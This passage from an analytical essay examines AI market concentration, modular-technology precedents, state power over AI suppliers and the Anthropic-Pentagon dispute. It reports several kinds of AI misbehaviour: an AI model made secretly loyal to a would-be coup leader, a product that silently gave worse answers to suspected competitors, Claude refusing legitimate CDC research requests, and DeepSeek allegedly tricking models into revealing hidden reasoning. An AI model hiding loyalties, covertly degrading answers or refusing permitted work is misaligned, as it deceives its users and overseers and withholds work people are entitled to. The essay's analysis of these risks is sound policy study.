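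A leading developer can also try to stop rivals from copying its models. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* recounts that OpenAI hides its models' step-by-step reasoning from users and accused DeepSeek of tricking the models into revealing it. Anthropic adopted a policy under which its product could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competing system, then reversed it after researchers objected, according to Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. Konwinski criticizes Anthropic for assuming the decision was its to make. A developer that sells its best model only to chosen partners may threaten competition more, because outsiders can't get the model's answers to train on.

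### Many leading models, three leading companies

The lead among closed models also seems to change quickly. Epoch AI measured the time from each leading model's release until the release of a model with a higher ECI score. GPT-4 led for 352 days, while the 17 models that took the lead after it, up to June 2026, held it for a median of about seven weeks. Some of these changes may not be real, because Epoch AI counted any higher score as a change of leader, even when the difference was within the margin of error.

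Counting companies instead of models gives a different result. In Epoch AI's table of record-setting models, the lead passed from one company to another only nine times between March 2023 and June 2026, always among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. OpenAI held it on about 86% of the days, or 80% excluding GPT-4's long run. Between December 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI models lost the lead three times, each time to OpenAI's next model.

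Still, customers can benefit from competition even if the same company is usually first, provided the others are close behind. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026, it was less than one point ahead of OpenAI's best model. A customer that Anthropic turned away could have got nearly the same capability from OpenAI. That alternative limits what either company can charge, but very few companies decide who gets the most capable AI.

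### What the falling prices measure

Epoch AI measured how quickly a fixed level of ability gets cheaper by tracking the cheapest models to reach a given benchmark score and fitting a trend to their prices. In March 2023, GPT-4 got 33% of a set of PhD-level science questions right and cost $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 got 53% right and cost 12 cents per million tokens. The trend showed the price of matching GPT-4's score falling 40-fold per year. Across six benchmarks, the falls ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold per year, but the data end in March 2025 and the fastest falls were recent, so they may not have lasted.

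Even a monopolist tends to cut its prices when its costs fall, so cheaper tokens don't prove that suppliers are competing. Changes in which company made the cheapest model are better evidence. After OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, the cheapest model that matched GPT-4's science score came in turn from Mistral, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so competition clearly worked at that level of ability.

But customers pay for finished work, and newer models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. If the price per token falls tenfold and a task takes five times as many tokens, the cost of the task falls by only half.

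Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore looked at the cost of running a whole benchmark. They found that the cost of reaching a given score falls by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year, and that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has come from using more expensive models. *The Price of Progress* also cites work by Erol and colleagues on "cost-of-pass", the cost of an attempt divided by the chance that it succeeds. A model that costs 10 cents an attempt and succeeds half the time has a cost-of-pass of 20 cents.

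| Study | What it prices | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | A million tokens, at a fixed score | 9- to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running a benchmark, at a fixed score | 5- to 10-fold |
| Erol and colleagues | One correct answer on two sets of maths problems | 24.5-fold and 3.23-fold |

Costs per task don't always fall more slowly than costs per token. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* also measures the cost of reaching a given score, and halving every two months means a 64-fold fall per year. GPT-4's result on one set of unusual coding problems cost about 60 cents to reach with GPT-4 and later about a seventh of a cent with an open Llama model. The choice of task seems to matter at least as much as whether a study measures cost per token or per result.

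These studies all measure the price of an old level of ability, whereas *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) examines what suppliers charge for each class of model. The price of economy models halved every 1.1 years and that of mid-range models every 1.55 years. Flagship prices showed no clear downward trend, partly because reasoning models cost about 31.5 times as much as others on average. The hospital's invoice software therefore gets cheaper every year, but a customer that always needs the newest model may save little or nothing.

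### How often customers switch

Many models are now easy to access. OpenRouter, for example, offers hundreds through a common interface, and Du collected data there on 318 of them. Some companies already use several suppliers, as Cursor did when OpenAI threatened to withdraw its models.

It is less clear how often ordinary firms switch suppliers. In the July 2025 Menlo Ventures survey, only 11% of companies building on these models had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. In the same survey, OpenAI's share of business use fell from 50% to 25% in about a year and a half. Both can be true because the market was growing fast. If total use quadruples while OpenAI's share halves, use of its models still doubles. Rivals can gain share by winning new work even if few customers leave, so quick changes in market share don't show that existing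 customers can easily switch.

Changing the line of code is the easy part of switching suppliers. In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) list workflows, fine-tuning, prompt libraries and other software built around the model as things that tie a customer to its supplier. The scan reader's vendor would have to rewrite instructions tuned to the old model, then test the new one on thousands of old scans. If the system stores each hospital's preferences, the vendor would have to move those too. Each hospital's security staff may then have to approve another company's access to patient records.

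Suppose all this costs $100,000, the vendor pays $200,000 a year for its model, and a rival charges 30% less. Switching saves $60,000 a year and pays for itself in 20 months. If every supplier then cuts its prices by 90%, switching saves only $6,000 a year and takes nearly 17 years to pay off. Cheaper AI can therefore make customers less likely to leave an expensive supplier, unless they use so much more of it that their bills don't fall. The vendor is still better off than before the price cuts, but its threat to leave over price is no longer very credible.

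Difficulty switching can affect safety as well as price. In Burnat and Davidson's economic model, a customer that can't easily leave has less reason to monitor its supplier, because it can do little about any problems it finds. The supplier is then less likely to get caught and spends less on preventing harm. In a worked example, cutting the switching-cost parameter from 9 to 1 lowers the chance of harm from 37% to 27%. The values are invented, so the size of the effect is only illustrative, but the mechanism could easily apply to a hospital. If the hospital had no alternative to its AI scan reader, it might stop paying radiologists to check the results.

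## Modular technologies that consolidated and some that did not

Engineers built the personal computer (PC) from separate, replaceable parts, as Drexler expects them to build AI. In the late 1990s, a hospital that disliked one PC maker's terms could buy nearly identical machines from dozens of others. But it could not refuse Microsoft's terms, because almost all PCs ran Windows and most of the hospital's software ran on it. Several other modular technologies have histories long enough to compare.

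### Design rules

A product is modular if people can change one part without changing the others, as long as every part follows a shared interface. Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark, who developed an influential theory of modularity at Harvard Business School, call these shared requirements design rules. *The Option Value of Modularity in Design* distinguishes hidden modules, whose design affects nothing outside them, from visible modules, which contain the rules other designers have to follow. The inside of a disk drive is mostly hidden, but its connection to the computer is visible.

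Baldwin (2017), in *Explaining the Vertical-to-Horizontal Transition in the Computer Industry*, shows why modularity is valuable with the example of a computer that has four parts. Engineers redesign each part, and each redesign is equally likely to add or subtract $20 of value. If the parts are inseparable, the buyer has to take all four new designs or none. If they are modular, the buyer can take the improvements and keep the old version of any part that got worse. When two parts improve and two get worse, the inseparable computer gains nothing and the modular one gains $40. Averaged over all possible results, the gain is $15 for the inseparable computer and $40 for the modular one.

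Modular design also lets outsiders compete, because a firm with a better disk drive doesn't have to make the rest of the computer. IBM discovered this with System/360, its mid-1960s family of mainframe computers. Many employees knew the design rules, and most of the rules were too obvious to patent. By the early 1970s, other companies were selling cheaper storage and memory devices that plugged into IBM's machines. IBM sued some of these companies and used prices, contract terms and changes to the interfaces against them, but many survived.

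IBM still remained very profitable. Its managers found they could tolerate competition in some parts of the system if they controlled how the whole system developed. Baldwin also points out that a firm can control digital design rules without owning many physical assets. Modularity therefore makes the market for parts easier to enter but leaves power with whoever sets the interface, already has the users, or makes a part that nobody else can.

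### Where the profit goes

Clayton Christensen, a business scholar known for his theory of disruptive innovation, thought he could predict which part would make the money. In a 2004 talk, transcribed in Asymco's *Ten years ago* (2014), he argued that when a product isn't yet good enough, the best version comes from a company that designs all the parts to fit together. He said IBM had 70% of the market and 95% of the profit in the early years of computing.

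Once a product is more than good enough for most customers, they start to care more about getting exactly what they want, quickly. Standard interfaces become the norm, and any computer assembler can match another's machine by buying the same parts. Profit then moves to the layer that is not yet modular, because its performance still limits the whole product.

Christensen called this the law of conservation of modularity. Where two layers meet, one has to adapt so that the other can perform as well as possible. Programmers had to fit their applications to Windows, because Microsoft wouldn't rewrite Windows for them. But anyone can modify Linux, an open-source operating system, to suit an application. Christensen therefore expected Linux to shift profit to the products that ran on it, such as Google's search engine.

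Christensen's own forecasts were less reliable than the word "law" suggests. Stratechery's *What Clayton Christensen Got Wrong* reports that he thought the iPod was doomed and predicted that the iPhone would fail. It is hard to predict when customers will stop paying for a better product. The theory is also about profit, but a company can give a layer away and still use it to control access to customers.

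### The IBM-compatible PC

IBM introduced its PC in 1981, with an operating system from Microsoft and a processor from Intel. Microsoft kept the right to sell the operating system to other computer makers. Rivals then reproduced the BIOS, the small program that connected IBM's hardware to the operating system, which let them build computers that ran the same software without relying on IBM. They still needed Microsoft and Intel.

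In 1985, IBM accounted for more than half of the computer industry's stock-market value, according to Baldwin. By 1995, Microsoft was first, a much smaller IBM was second and Intel was third. Hundreds of new firms had joined the industry, and value was less concentrated overall.

The operating-system layer became extremely concentrated during the same period. According to the court's 1999 findings in the US government's case against Microsoft, the company's share of operating systems for Intel-compatible PCs was above 90% in every year of the previous decade and at least 95% in the last couple of years. Its share would still have been well above 80% with Apple's computers included.

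The main cause was what the court called the applications barrier to entry. Developers wrote programs for Windows because most people used it, and people used Windows because most programs ran on it. A competitor with a good operating system could still have few programs to offer. In its April 2000 ruling, reprinted in Scoop's *Microsoft Court Ruling*, the court said that this barrier would have protected Microsoft even if the company had kept its prices substantially above the competitive level for a long time.

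Intel was less secure than Microsoft, at least in cheap computers. Christensen said that in the late 1990s Intel's share of processors for entry-level machines fell from 90% to 30% in 18 months, as AMD and Cyrix undercut it. Their processors ran the same programs as Intel's, so computer makers could switch without their customers having to give anything up, which was not true of any rival to Windows.

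Modularity made IBM's loss of control possible, but IBM's management contributed. Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson found that the independent unit IBM created for the PC was very successful at first. As it grew, it had to share important assets with the older businesses, which caused severe conflict. IBM eventually gave the older businesses control of the PC unit, which effectively crippled it. A better-run IBM might have kept control of the PC's design rules for longer.

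### Email

Anyone can run an email server, and any server can send messages to any other. In the early 1990s, universities and companies mostly ran their own, so no provider had a large share of the world's mailboxes. Google launched Gmail in 2004 and said in 2018 that it had 1.5 billion users. Exact shares are hard to work out because many people have several accounts, and Google or Microsoft may host the email for a company's own domain.

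Mailbox hosting was the layer that consolidated, and spam was an important cause. Mark Nottingham's *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* (RFC 9518) explains that defences against spam have become so complicated that many organisations prefer to pay a specialist. Suppose keeping up with them takes one employee who costs $60,000 a year. That is $1,200 per mailbox for a clinic with 50 mailboxes, and about a tenth of a cent per mailbox for a provider with 50 million.

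Spam filtering also gives large providers power over small ones, because each provider decides which messages to reject. Suppose 40% of a clinic's patients use one large provider. If that provider wrongly treats the clinic's messages as spam, the clinic can't email 40% of its patients. If the clinic rejects the provider's messages, hardly any of the provider's users will notice. In 2024, Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to authenticate their messages and let people unsubscribe with one click. These rules are sensible, but two companies could impose them on much of the network without changing the email standard.

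The standard still protects some customers. An organisation that owns its domain name can move its mailboxes to another host and keep its addresses, but someone with a Gmail address who switches providers has to tell everyone their new one.

### Web search and cloud hosting

Anybody could put up a web page that any browser could open, so early users widely expected the web to decentralise publishing. But people also needed a way to find pages, and publishers needed computers to serve them.

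In the late 1990s, Google was one of several search engines. In 2024, an American court ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, and found that it handled 80% of American searches in 2009 and nearly 90% by 2020. Scale helped, because Google had more searches to learn from and more advertising revenue to spend on improvements. Google also bought other companies, including, in 2008, DoubleClick, whose software helped websites sell advertising space. The purchase strengthened Google in advertising, which funded its search engine, even though DoubleClick wasn't a rival search engine.

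Default placement was another cause. In 2021, Google paid browser developers, phone makers and mobile carriers more than $26 billion to make its search engine the default. Users can switch search engines in seconds without moving any files, but Allcott and colleagues found that many never try an alternative. Easy switching does little to limit a supplier's power if customers don't know whether the alternative is any good.

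Cloud hosting developed differently. Hosting as a whole became more concentrated as work moved to the cloud, while the cloud market itself went from one main supplier to three. Organisations used to own their servers or rent them from one of many hosting companies. Amazon started renting out computing power in 2006 and had the new market nearly to itself for several years. By 2025, Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 63% of cloud revenue.

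Economies of scale explain much of this consolidation. How easily a customer can switch providers depends on what it rents. A hospital that uses only standard Linux servers can move fairly easily, but one that has built its systems around Amazon's own databases may have to rewrite those systems.

### Android

Google bought Android, then a small start-up, in 2005, and the first Android phone came out in 2008. Google published the operating system's code so that any phone maker could use it. The research firm Gartner estimated that Android ran on about 4% of the smartphones sold in 2009 and 78% of those sold in 2013. Dozens of companies sold phones, so phone making stayed competitive.

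Google kept control of a different layer, which consisted of the Play Store and the services that many apps depend on. The European Commission ruled in 2018 that Google had used this control illegally. Phone makers that wanted the Play Store had to install Google's search app and browser, and promise not to sell phones that ran unapproved versions of Android. Google also paid some of them not to install any other search engine. The Commission fined Google €4.34 billion, which an EU court reduced to about €4.1 billion in 2022.

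Christensen's theory doesn't fit this case neatly. In his 2004 talk, he said that when he heard Nokia was almost giving away its phone operating system, his first reaction was that Nokia was giving up the place where the money would be made. Google gave its phone operating system away completely and made money from search advertising and app sales.

Android's open code gave Huawei a usable alternative only where customers already had other ways to get apps. In 2019, the American government restricted exports to Huawei, and Google stopped supplying its apps, including its app store, for new Huawei phones. Huawei could still use the open code, but its phone sales outside China collapsed, though later restrictions on chips also contributed. In China, where Google's store doesn't operate, several phone makers run their own stores on the same code.

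### Podcasts and Linux distributions

A podcast publisher lists its episodes in an RSS feed, a file that any podcast app can read to find and download the audio. Apple added podcasts to iTunes in 2005, and for years it had the most popular directory. But publishers chose where to host their audio, and other apps could read the same feeds. A publisher that changed hosting companies could redirect its feed and keep its subscribers, so switching hosts was much easier than giving up a Gmail address.

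Spotify tried to make podcasts more exclusive. It bought the studio Gimlet and the hosting service Anchor in 2019, and made Joe Rogan's popular show exclusive to its app in 2020. In 2024, it signed a new contract that let him publish elsewhere. An exclusive show loses its listeners on other apps, so Spotify had to pay enough to make up for that loss.

Almost anyone can still publish a podcast, but listening is fairly concentrated. The polling firm Edison Research found in 2024 that 31% of weekly podcast listeners in the United States mainly used YouTube, 27% Spotify and 15% Apple. YouTube keeps its own copies of episodes and decides which to recommend. A publisher that gets most of its audience from YouTube can't take that audience elsewhere by redirecting its feed.

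Linux has remained divided among many distributions for longer. A distribution combines the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, with other software and regular updates. There are hundreds of distributions because the kernel's licence lets anyone copy and change it. In December 2020, the distributor Red Hat announced that it would end CentOS Linux, a free copy of its paid product. By the following summer, two other groups had released replacements, AlmaLinux and Rocky Linux. CentOS users could switch to either one because both ran the same programs as CentOS.

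Android phones also use the Linux kernel, so an open kernel can't be the whole explanation. A rival phone system also needs an app store that developers already support, whereas a new Linux distribution can use thousands of existing programs. At Christensen's talk, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly argued from the audience that the real skill of Linux companies was assembling software. If he was right, that helps explain why there are so many Linux companies, because a small group can learn to assemble software without spending billions or attracting users first.

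Linux is also concentrated at other layers. Nearly all distributions depend on one kernel project, and many customers run their distribution in Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's cloud. The kernel's maintainers have less power than a cloud company, because they can't stop anyone from using code they have already released. But maintaining a separate version of the kernel would be expensive, so most distributors accept the maintainers' decisions.

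### What open standards leave undecided

All these cases had an open interface somewhere, but the results varied.

| Case | Open interface | Scarce layer | Switching cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC | Standard hardware connections | Operating system with the most programs | High | Many PC makers, Microsoft above 90% |
| Email | Mail protocols | Trusted mailbox hosting | Low with your own domain | A few very large hosts, many small ones |
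| Web search | Web protocols | Default placement and scale | Very low, but few people compare | Google near 90% in the United States |
| Cloud | Standard servers and Linux | Large data centres | Depends on the services used | Three firms with 63% |
| Android | Published operating-system code | App store and Google's services | High for phone makers outside China | Many phone makers, one main store outside China |
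| Podcasts | RSS feeds | Large audiences | Low for RSS subscribers | Many publishers, three main apps |
| Linux distributions | Published code and shared programs | Kernel expertise | Low between close copies | Hundreds of distributions |

Nottingham argues that open technical standards may be necessary to avoid centralisation but aren't sufficient, because many causes of centralisation are economic, social or legal. He defines centralisation as a state in which only one entity or a small group can observe, control or profit from some function of the internet. By that definition, a service that runs on thousands of computers can still be centralised.

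Companies can also decline to use the open part of a standard. XMPP, a standard for chat, lets users of one service message users of another, much as email does. Many of the largest services built on XMPP didn't allow this, so their users could message only people on the same service. Other companies add private extensions to a standard. Nottingham's example is SOAP, a flexible standard for exchanging data between programs, which did so little by itself that vendors could require customers to use the vendors' own additions.

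Reducing control at one layer can increase it at another. The PC industry, for example, took power from IBM and gave much of it to Microsoft. Nottingham writes in *What Can Internet Standards Do About Centralization?* that centralisation "has a habit of popping up elsewhere", but he thinks standards can help by making it easier to switch suppliers, provided more than one has a working version of the standard. He also accepts that some functions need a centre. The domain name system, for example, has to give everyone the same answer, so many different groups share in governing it.

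### How closely AI services resemble these cases

The PC is a good precedent for how foundation models relate to the services that use them. Baldwin notes that computers became more modular while each chip took on more functions and became a larger, indivisible part. A rival could replace the whole chip but couldn't supply only part of it. Similarly, separate firms can sell a scan reader and a billing checker while one model takes on the skills that both need.

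Search and Android are closer precedents for orchestrators, whose owners control the default choices even when the protocols are open. If Christensen's theory holds here, profit should stay with the model's developer for tasks where models aren't yet good enough, and move elsewhere for routine work such as coding invoices.

Customers also have to do more work to buy AI as separate modules. Baldwin thinks companies need to map their tasks, and the transfers between them, before they can use AI agents well, and that most have never done this, according to notes from her interview on The Innovation Show. A hospital that doesn't know how its triage and scheduling staff depend on each other may find it easier to buy both services from one vendor, even if better separate services exist.

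The comparison with Windows is weaker for switching. A program written for Windows usually wouldn't run on another operating system until somebody rewrote it. Foundation models accept instructions in ordinary language, so a vendor can often reuse much of its material with another model, though it still has to test the results. AI systems that write code could make switching even easier.

A user's history with a model might become a stronger barrier to switching than the instructions. In Techdirt's *Why Centralized AI Is Not Our Inevitable Future*, the software entrepreneur Alex Komoroske accepts that the supply of models may be centralised because they cost so much, but he worries more about companies bundling models with users' stored memories and personal information. A customer who left would then lose years of context, much as someone leaving Windows would have lost programs.

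Podcasts and Linux are poor precedents for frontier models, because a new podcast host or Linux distribution costs very little compared with a training run. They are better precedents for services built on small open-weight models. Microsoft had an advantage that AI developers lack. Once it had written a version of Windows, each extra copy cost almost nothing, and customers could use that version for years. An AI developer pays for computing each time someone uses its model, and competitors may soon release a better one. These costs favour a few suppliers but make it harder for any one of them to keep its lead.

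The table can't be used to estimate how often modular technologies consolidate, because five cases were chosen because a layer consolidated and two because they stayed more plural. Treating the table as a random sample would give a consolidation rate of about 71%, whether the true rate were 10% or 95%.

To estimate properly how often modular technologies consolidate, researchers would have to choose the technologies before knowing how they turned out, for example by taking every interface standard published in a given year. They would also have to decide in advance which layers to examine and what share counts as consolidation. Otherwise, when a market had many suppliers, they could search the layers beneath it until they found a concentrated one, as with the Linux kernel.

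The seven cases aren't independent either. Google is one of the largest suppliers in five of them: email, search, cloud hosting, phones and, through YouTube, podcasts. It could use profits from search to enter the other four, so the table partly shows how one very profitable company expanded.

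## State control over services run by private firms

Concentrated layers are useful to governments as well as to the companies that own them. A government would struggle to control thousands of AI services by giving orders to every vendor. But if nearly all the vendors rent from the same dozen developers and cloud companies, it can give orders to those companies instead, without owning any part of them.

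### Ways to command a private supplier

| Lever | What the state commands | Who must comply | How they can resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction over data centres | Hand over data, admit inspectors or stop a service | Companies that own or run the computers | Encrypt the data, move the work abroad, go to court |
| Export licences | Ship no chips or models without permission | Chip designers, manufacturers and resellers | Smuggle chips, rent them abroad, buy from another country |
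| Market access | Test, register or change a service before selling it | Any provider that wants the customers | Leave the market |
| Procurement terms | Accept the government's conditions of use | Companies that want government contracts | Turn down the contract |
| Emergency powers | Fill the government's orders first | Companies in the country | Challenge the order in court |
| Nationalisation | Give up ownership | Owners, and staff who stay | Sue, or resign |

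Several governments can have authority over the same data centre. The country where it stands can send inspectors, and the country where its owner is based can give orders to the owner. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, a warrant can require an American cloud company to hand over data it stores in Europe.

Export licences can extend state control further, to goods made in other countries. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to send the most advanced AI chips to China, including chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan with American technology. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue.

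Models are harder to control because they are only files. A US rule issued in January 2025 would have required licences to export the parameters of the most advanced closed models, but it exempted open-weight models. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply.

Conditions on market access work only if a firm wants the country's customers enough to comply. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it four weeks later with clearer privacy information and age checks. It might not have made these changes for a much smaller country.

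The main American emergency power is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president make companies put government orders ahead of others. Nationalisation is harder. President Truman seized the country's steel mills in April 1952 to keep them running during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months because Congress hadn't authorised the seizure. An American president who wanted to nationalise AI, as Dai thought some countries might, would probably need authorisation from Congress, and the government would also have to persuade the researchers to stay.

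### Where the computers are

Governments own little of the computing power that AI uses, so they mostly have to work through companies. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 AI supercomputers and reports that companies' share of the total computing power rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. About 75% of the total was in the United States and 15% in China. The data cover only an estimated 10–20% of the world's capacity, and Chinese owners have reasons not to disclose theirs, so the true American share may be closer to Litowitz and colleagues' figure of 50–60%.

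*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) distinguishes three senses in which a country can have its own computing: the data centres are on its territory, a domestic company owns them, or a domestic company designed the chips. The paper found that the large public cloud companies offered AI chips in only a little over thirty countries. Many of those countries depend on foreign owners for the data centres on their territory, and most depend on American chip designers, mainly Nvidia.

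A country can have many local AI companies and still depend on foreign governments. Suppose 200 local companies sell AI services to its hospitals, schools and courts. 180 of them rent American models, and the other 20 run open-weight models on Nvidia chips in local data centres. If the American government ordered American developers to stop serving the country, 180 services could stop that day. If it also refused to license exports of new chips, the other 20 would keep running, but if their chips last five years, they might lose a fifth of their capacity each year. The country would be no safer with 2,000 companies in the same proportions.

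In July 2025, Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner that the European Union had sanctioned because Russia's Rosneft owns nearly half of it. The European decision thus affected an Indian company through its American supplier. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US government tried to make the AI company Anthropic change its terms of use, and Anthropic refused. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had been using Claude Gov, Anthropic's model for national security work, since March 2025. The terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical way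 to enforce these limits and couldn't directly see how the military used the model.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept one on autonomous weapons, because it didn't think Claude was reliable enough for them, and one on surveillance, because it thought AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law hadn't anticipated.

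On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply the model without the restrictions. The first threat implied that the company was too dangerous for the military to use, and the second that the military couldn't do without it. Anthropic refused and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

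On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth also barred any company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Amazon and Google sell cloud computing to both the Pentagon and Anthropic, and Hegseth's order, taken literally, would have made them choose between the two. Anthropic could have lost the computers that run Claude for all its customers. It estimated that the measures could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns.

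The formal designation in March relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and that Hegseth had no authority to order a boycott. But she left the Pentagon free to stop buying from Anthropic.

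The D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals ruled against Anthropic on 25 September by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the D.C. case covers "any person". The majority concluded that the government didn't have to show hostile intent. It also thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public statements. The dissenting judge thought both laws required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

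The two courts disagree about the government's motive, but neither decision does much to protect the refusal itself. Judge Lin protected Anthropic's right to criticise the government. If the D.C. Circuit's decision stands, the Pentagon can treat a supplier as a security risk for insisting on limits, even if the supplier means no harm. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) asks whether a cloud company that threatened to cut off service over unpaid bills would now count as a risk too.

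On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

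The Pentagon can currently order its contractors to remove Anthropic's products from their Pentagon work, but the California injunction still blocks the wider measures. Parts of the government are still customers. On 1 December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that Anthropic had opened its cybersecurity model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to vetted security teams in the American public sector.

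Anthropic has so far managed to refuse. It kept its two limits and stayed in business, but it lost a large customer and spent most of a year in court. It could withstand this partly because it had many other customers. A small vendor that made 80% of its sales to military hospitals would probably have signed.

### Other suppliers as bargaining power

Having several suppliers mostly helped the government. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90% of the military's classified work had moved to other companies' models by September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him calling the earlier reliance on a single model a mistake.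 Leaving Anthropic took the Pentagon months, but it could manage the disruption.

A government is also more likely to get what it wants when it has several suppliers, because only one has to agree. Suppose each supplier has an 80% chance of refusing some demand, independently of the others. With one supplier, the government has a 20% chance of getting what it wants. With five, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Being able to turn down a vendor and use another protects a hospital, but it also lets a government get around a vendor's ethical objections.

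Suppliers don't decide independently, though. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic. In July, OpenAI said that its Pentagon contracts allowed no mass domestic surveillance and no use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The written limits the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI seem much like those it rejected from Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier dismissed OpenAI's arrangement as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. Outsiders can't check who is right without seeing how the Pentagon applies the contracts.

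A sole supplier wouldn't necessarily have been in a stronger position. The Pentagon couldn't have replaced it, so the government would have had more reason to use the Defense Production Act or nationalise the company. Nobody has tested in court whether the Act could force a developer to supply a model without its usual restrictions.

### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) focuses on refusals by individuals. Someone who wants to seize power illegally has always needed many people, including soldiers to control the streets and officials to carry out orders, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev soon collapsed. If AI systems and robots did the work of soldiers and officials, a leader would need far fewer willing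 people.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways AI could help one person or a small group take power. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal to the leader instead of the law. Someone could secretly make AI systems loyal to them while the systems appear to follow the law. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is much better than everyone else's at planning, persuasion or hacking. The first way requires machines that can use force reliably without people, and Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons on the grounds that Claude couldn't yet do that.

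Replacing soldiers with copies of one model also removes individual differences in who would refuse an order. If an order goes to 1,000 soldiers and each has a 10% chance of refusing, about 100 will refuse. A thousand copies of the same model will probably all obey or all refuse. The leader can test a copy in private and pick another model if it refuses, whereas asking soldiers in advance whether they would obey might expose the plot.

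Dividing the work among many services doesn't restore this check, and it could make matters worse. Suppose a president wants to arrest the opposition's leaders. One service looks up addresses, a second schedules vehicles, and a third fills in detention forms. The scheduling service receives only times and places, so even if its developer trained it to refuse illegal orders, it can't tell that this one is illegal. An all-purpose agent that ran the whole operation would be more likely to recognise that. Clerks in a large bureaucracy also see only part of the work, but they can learn what it is for from the news and from one another.

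Separate owners could provide a check if they could see what their services were doing and withdraw them. Once Anthropic had delivered a model to the Pentagon's systems, it couldn't see what the model was doing, change it or shut it down. After delivery, the only refusals left are the ones the developer has trained into the model.

The D.C. Circuit accepted that this training could be a security risk because it might constrain military operations. A developer that trained its model to refuse to help with a coup might therefore have to convince the Pentagon that the model wouldn't refuse anything legal. That is hard to prove, since Claude had already refused some legitimate requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a problem Anthropic later fixed.

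### The case for strong public authority

The Pentagon's worry is reasonable, because a developer that can train a model to refuse illegal orders could also train it to obey the developer. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear this kind of secret loyalty. They want independent experts to audit models for hidden loyalties, and several independent parties to have access to the most capable systems. A private company might not allow the audits unless a government required them.

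In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. There is also a democratic argument for this view, since voters can remove a government but not Anthropic's board. People who like Anthropic's two limits might feel differently if another developer refused to let the government use its model to catch tax evaders.

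Governments also protect customers from suppliers. A government can inspect a supplier's data centre or block a merger through competition law, which a hospital can't do itself. The government can also require suppliers to give three months' notice before cutting a hospital off. If states were too weak to give such orders, the companies that own the scarce layers would have more power over everyone else.

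These arguments support rules that apply to every supplier and that a company can challenge before they take effect, but not punishing one company by ordering its other customers to stop buying from it. Someone can therefore want much stricter regulation of AI companies and still think Hegseth's boycott was wrong.

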